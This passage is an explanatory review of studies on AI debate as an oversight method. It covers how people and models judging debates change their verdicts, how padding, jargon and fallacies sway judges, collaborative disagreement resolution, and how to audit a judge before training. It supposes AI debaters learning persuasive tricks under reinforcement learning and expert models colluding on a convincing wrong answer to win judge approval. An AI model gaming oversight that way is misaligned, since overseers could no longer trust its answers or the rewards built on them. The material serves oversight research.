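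In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study that measured the beliefs of 507 people before and after they read a debate. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or lost interest after concluding that they weren't viable. For this pair, participants first said whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence. They chose again after reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

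Each person judged one debate, and the debaters did not know what that person believed. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, removing some participants at random if necessary.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The table converts the study's percentages into counts and adds Claude Sonnet 4, one of the language models that judged the same material.

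| Judge and format | Right before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 38 of 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 53 of 92 |
| People, consultancy | 41 of 80 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 39 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 162 of 190 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 150 of 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 162 of 192 | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 147 of 192 |

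Consultancy changed right answers about as often as wrong ones, as one would expect if people followed a consultant who argued for the truth half the time. Debate changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. But people who started with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time after a debate, up from 20%.

The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* overstates the contrast. Claude abandoned right answers at about the same rate as people did, but it had far fewer wrong answers to correct, so these errors lowered its accuracy more. Among the other models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

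To create judges with wrong starting beliefs, the researchers wrote a belief into each judge's instructions. Debate then reinforced Claude's assigned belief, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% with the wrong belief. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

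### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues formed the human panels in this study afterwards, by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their votes. The members of a panel never met. The panels' accuracy rose from 46% to 65% with weighted voting and from 43% to 63% with simple majority voting.

In a separate condition, groups of people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Before the discussion, the debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62% and average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. Combining people's independent votes therefore looks more useful than having them discuss the case, though the study did not compare the two on the same groups.

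Discussion had a worse effect on panels made up of copies of Claude. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Even in panels of three that didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time.

Panels of seven judges drawn from several models, each with an invented background, did better. Their accuracy was 61% before the debate, 58% after it, and 64% after discussion, a net gain of only three percentage points. Since both the models and the backgrounds varied, the study doesn't show which kind of diversity helped.

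### Style without new evidence

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, tested whether people respond to how debaters argue. Its 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. Both sides drew on the same story and could not invent facts. The researchers then rewrote the later speeches of either the true side or the false side in one of four ways: organising them around facts from that side's opening, making them longer, adding professional jargon or using logical fallacies.

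The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards that side and none away from it, so the average probably overstates the effect of an arbitrary trick. But reinforcement learning would also select tricks that work, which makes the result more relevant to training.

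Noticing the tricks gave limited protection. Only 30% of people who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the side that had changed its style. Those who did chose that side less often than others did (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read an unaltered debate also thought they had noticed bias.

People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this to speaking order, but the order never varied within a story. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories, and people did best on those two. Speaking first may have helped, or those stories may just have been easier. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, where the judge was a language model, the second speaker had the advantage.

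### Why the two human studies differ

Carro and colleagues compared verdicts before and after a debate and found that debate helped people. The detective study found that debate was open to manipulation, but it compared altered with unaltered debates and collected no verdicts beforehand, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt. The two findings are compatible, because a format can improve people's judgment on average and still reward a debater for padding its speeches.

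The tasks also differed in how much they favored the correct side. A reader who doubts that supersonic passenger flight ever existed can learn from a debater that Concorde entered service in 1976, and the opponent has to deny a real event. In the detective stories, both sides argued from the same clues, and the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty. Even in the unaltered debates, people identified the culprit only about 51% of the time. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack.

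The results on confidence conflict more directly. Among people who had read the science debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. In the detective study, the most confident people were right less than half the time. Perhaps learning a missing fact gives people good reason to be confident, while a neat interpretation of ambiguous clues can make them overconfident. Neither study tested this explanation, but a developer shouldn't assume that confident verdicts are safe to use as rewards.

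### Letting the models settle it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, also tested its proposal that models reach agreement instead of debating. Two expert models start with different answers and identify the point their disagreement depends on. Either may adopt the other's answer at any stage. The judge sees the discussion and gives the final answer. In the debate version, neither expert may change its answer.

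The experiment used 620 graduate-level and expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the experts disagreed and exactly one expert was right. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
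| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Debate seemed to help these judges enormously, but apparently only by showing them which answers were plausible, and they learned almost nothing about which was true. Guessing between two answers, one of them right, would score 50%, and debate averaged 49.2% across both pairs. Collaborative resolution averaged 62.1%.

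With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the experts' disagreement that an agreed answer hid. Collaboration was not necessarily worse for them than no help.

For the weakest judges, much of the benefit of collaboration may come from not having to decide between the experts. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer almost every time, even when it was wrong. On average, trusting the better expert would have been slightly more accurate than collaboration, although a developer might not know which expert is better. The method also assumes that both models are actually trying to reach the right answer. If training rewarded them for the judge's approval, they could get it by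 agreeing on a convincing wrong answer, with no opponent to object.

### Auditing a judge before training

These results suggest that a developer should test a judge on cases with known answers before using its verdicts as a reward. The judge gives one verdict after seeing only the answer and another after hearing the arguments. The developer then counts separately how often the arguments change a wrong verdict to a right one and how often they do the reverse.

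Let a be the judge's accuracy at the start, c the share of wrong verdicts that the arguments correct and h the share of right verdicts that they overturn. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ah

In Carro and colleagues' study, people who read debates started with 41% accuracy. They then corrected 35% of their wrong verdicts and abandoned 11% of their right ones, for a net gain of 16 points. A judge that started at 85% and changed its verdicts at the same rates would lose about 4 points, because it would have many more right verdicts to abandon. With these rates, debate helps only judges that start below about 77%. The average gain in one group is therefore a poor guide to the gain for a judge with a different starting accuracy, and the audit needs plenty of cases where the judge starts out wrong and plenty where it starts out right. The study had 54 wrong initial verdicts, which leaves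 a margin of about 13 points either side of the 35% correction rate. About 350 would reduce the margin to 5 points.

The test should include the arguments most likely to mislead judges. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest checking first whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies what the critic alleges. To test for bluffing, some critics should attack correct answers and defend incorrect ones. The detective study suggests adding padded and jargon-filled versions of the same arguments, and swapping the speaking order within each case. Some judges should hear the argument without giving a verdict first, since committing to an answer can change how they respond.

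Faulty labels can invalidate such an audit. In an earlier experiment by Elasky's team on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. The team traced the difference to errors in the benchmark. One task was to generate a series of dates that included both endpoints, so January 1 to 10 should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, so the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

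A judge can also pass the audit and fail later, because training can produce arguments that the audit did not include, such as the critic's last-turn accusations in the Qwen maths experiment. A developer would have to repeat the audit during training, with new labelled cases and arguments from the current models.
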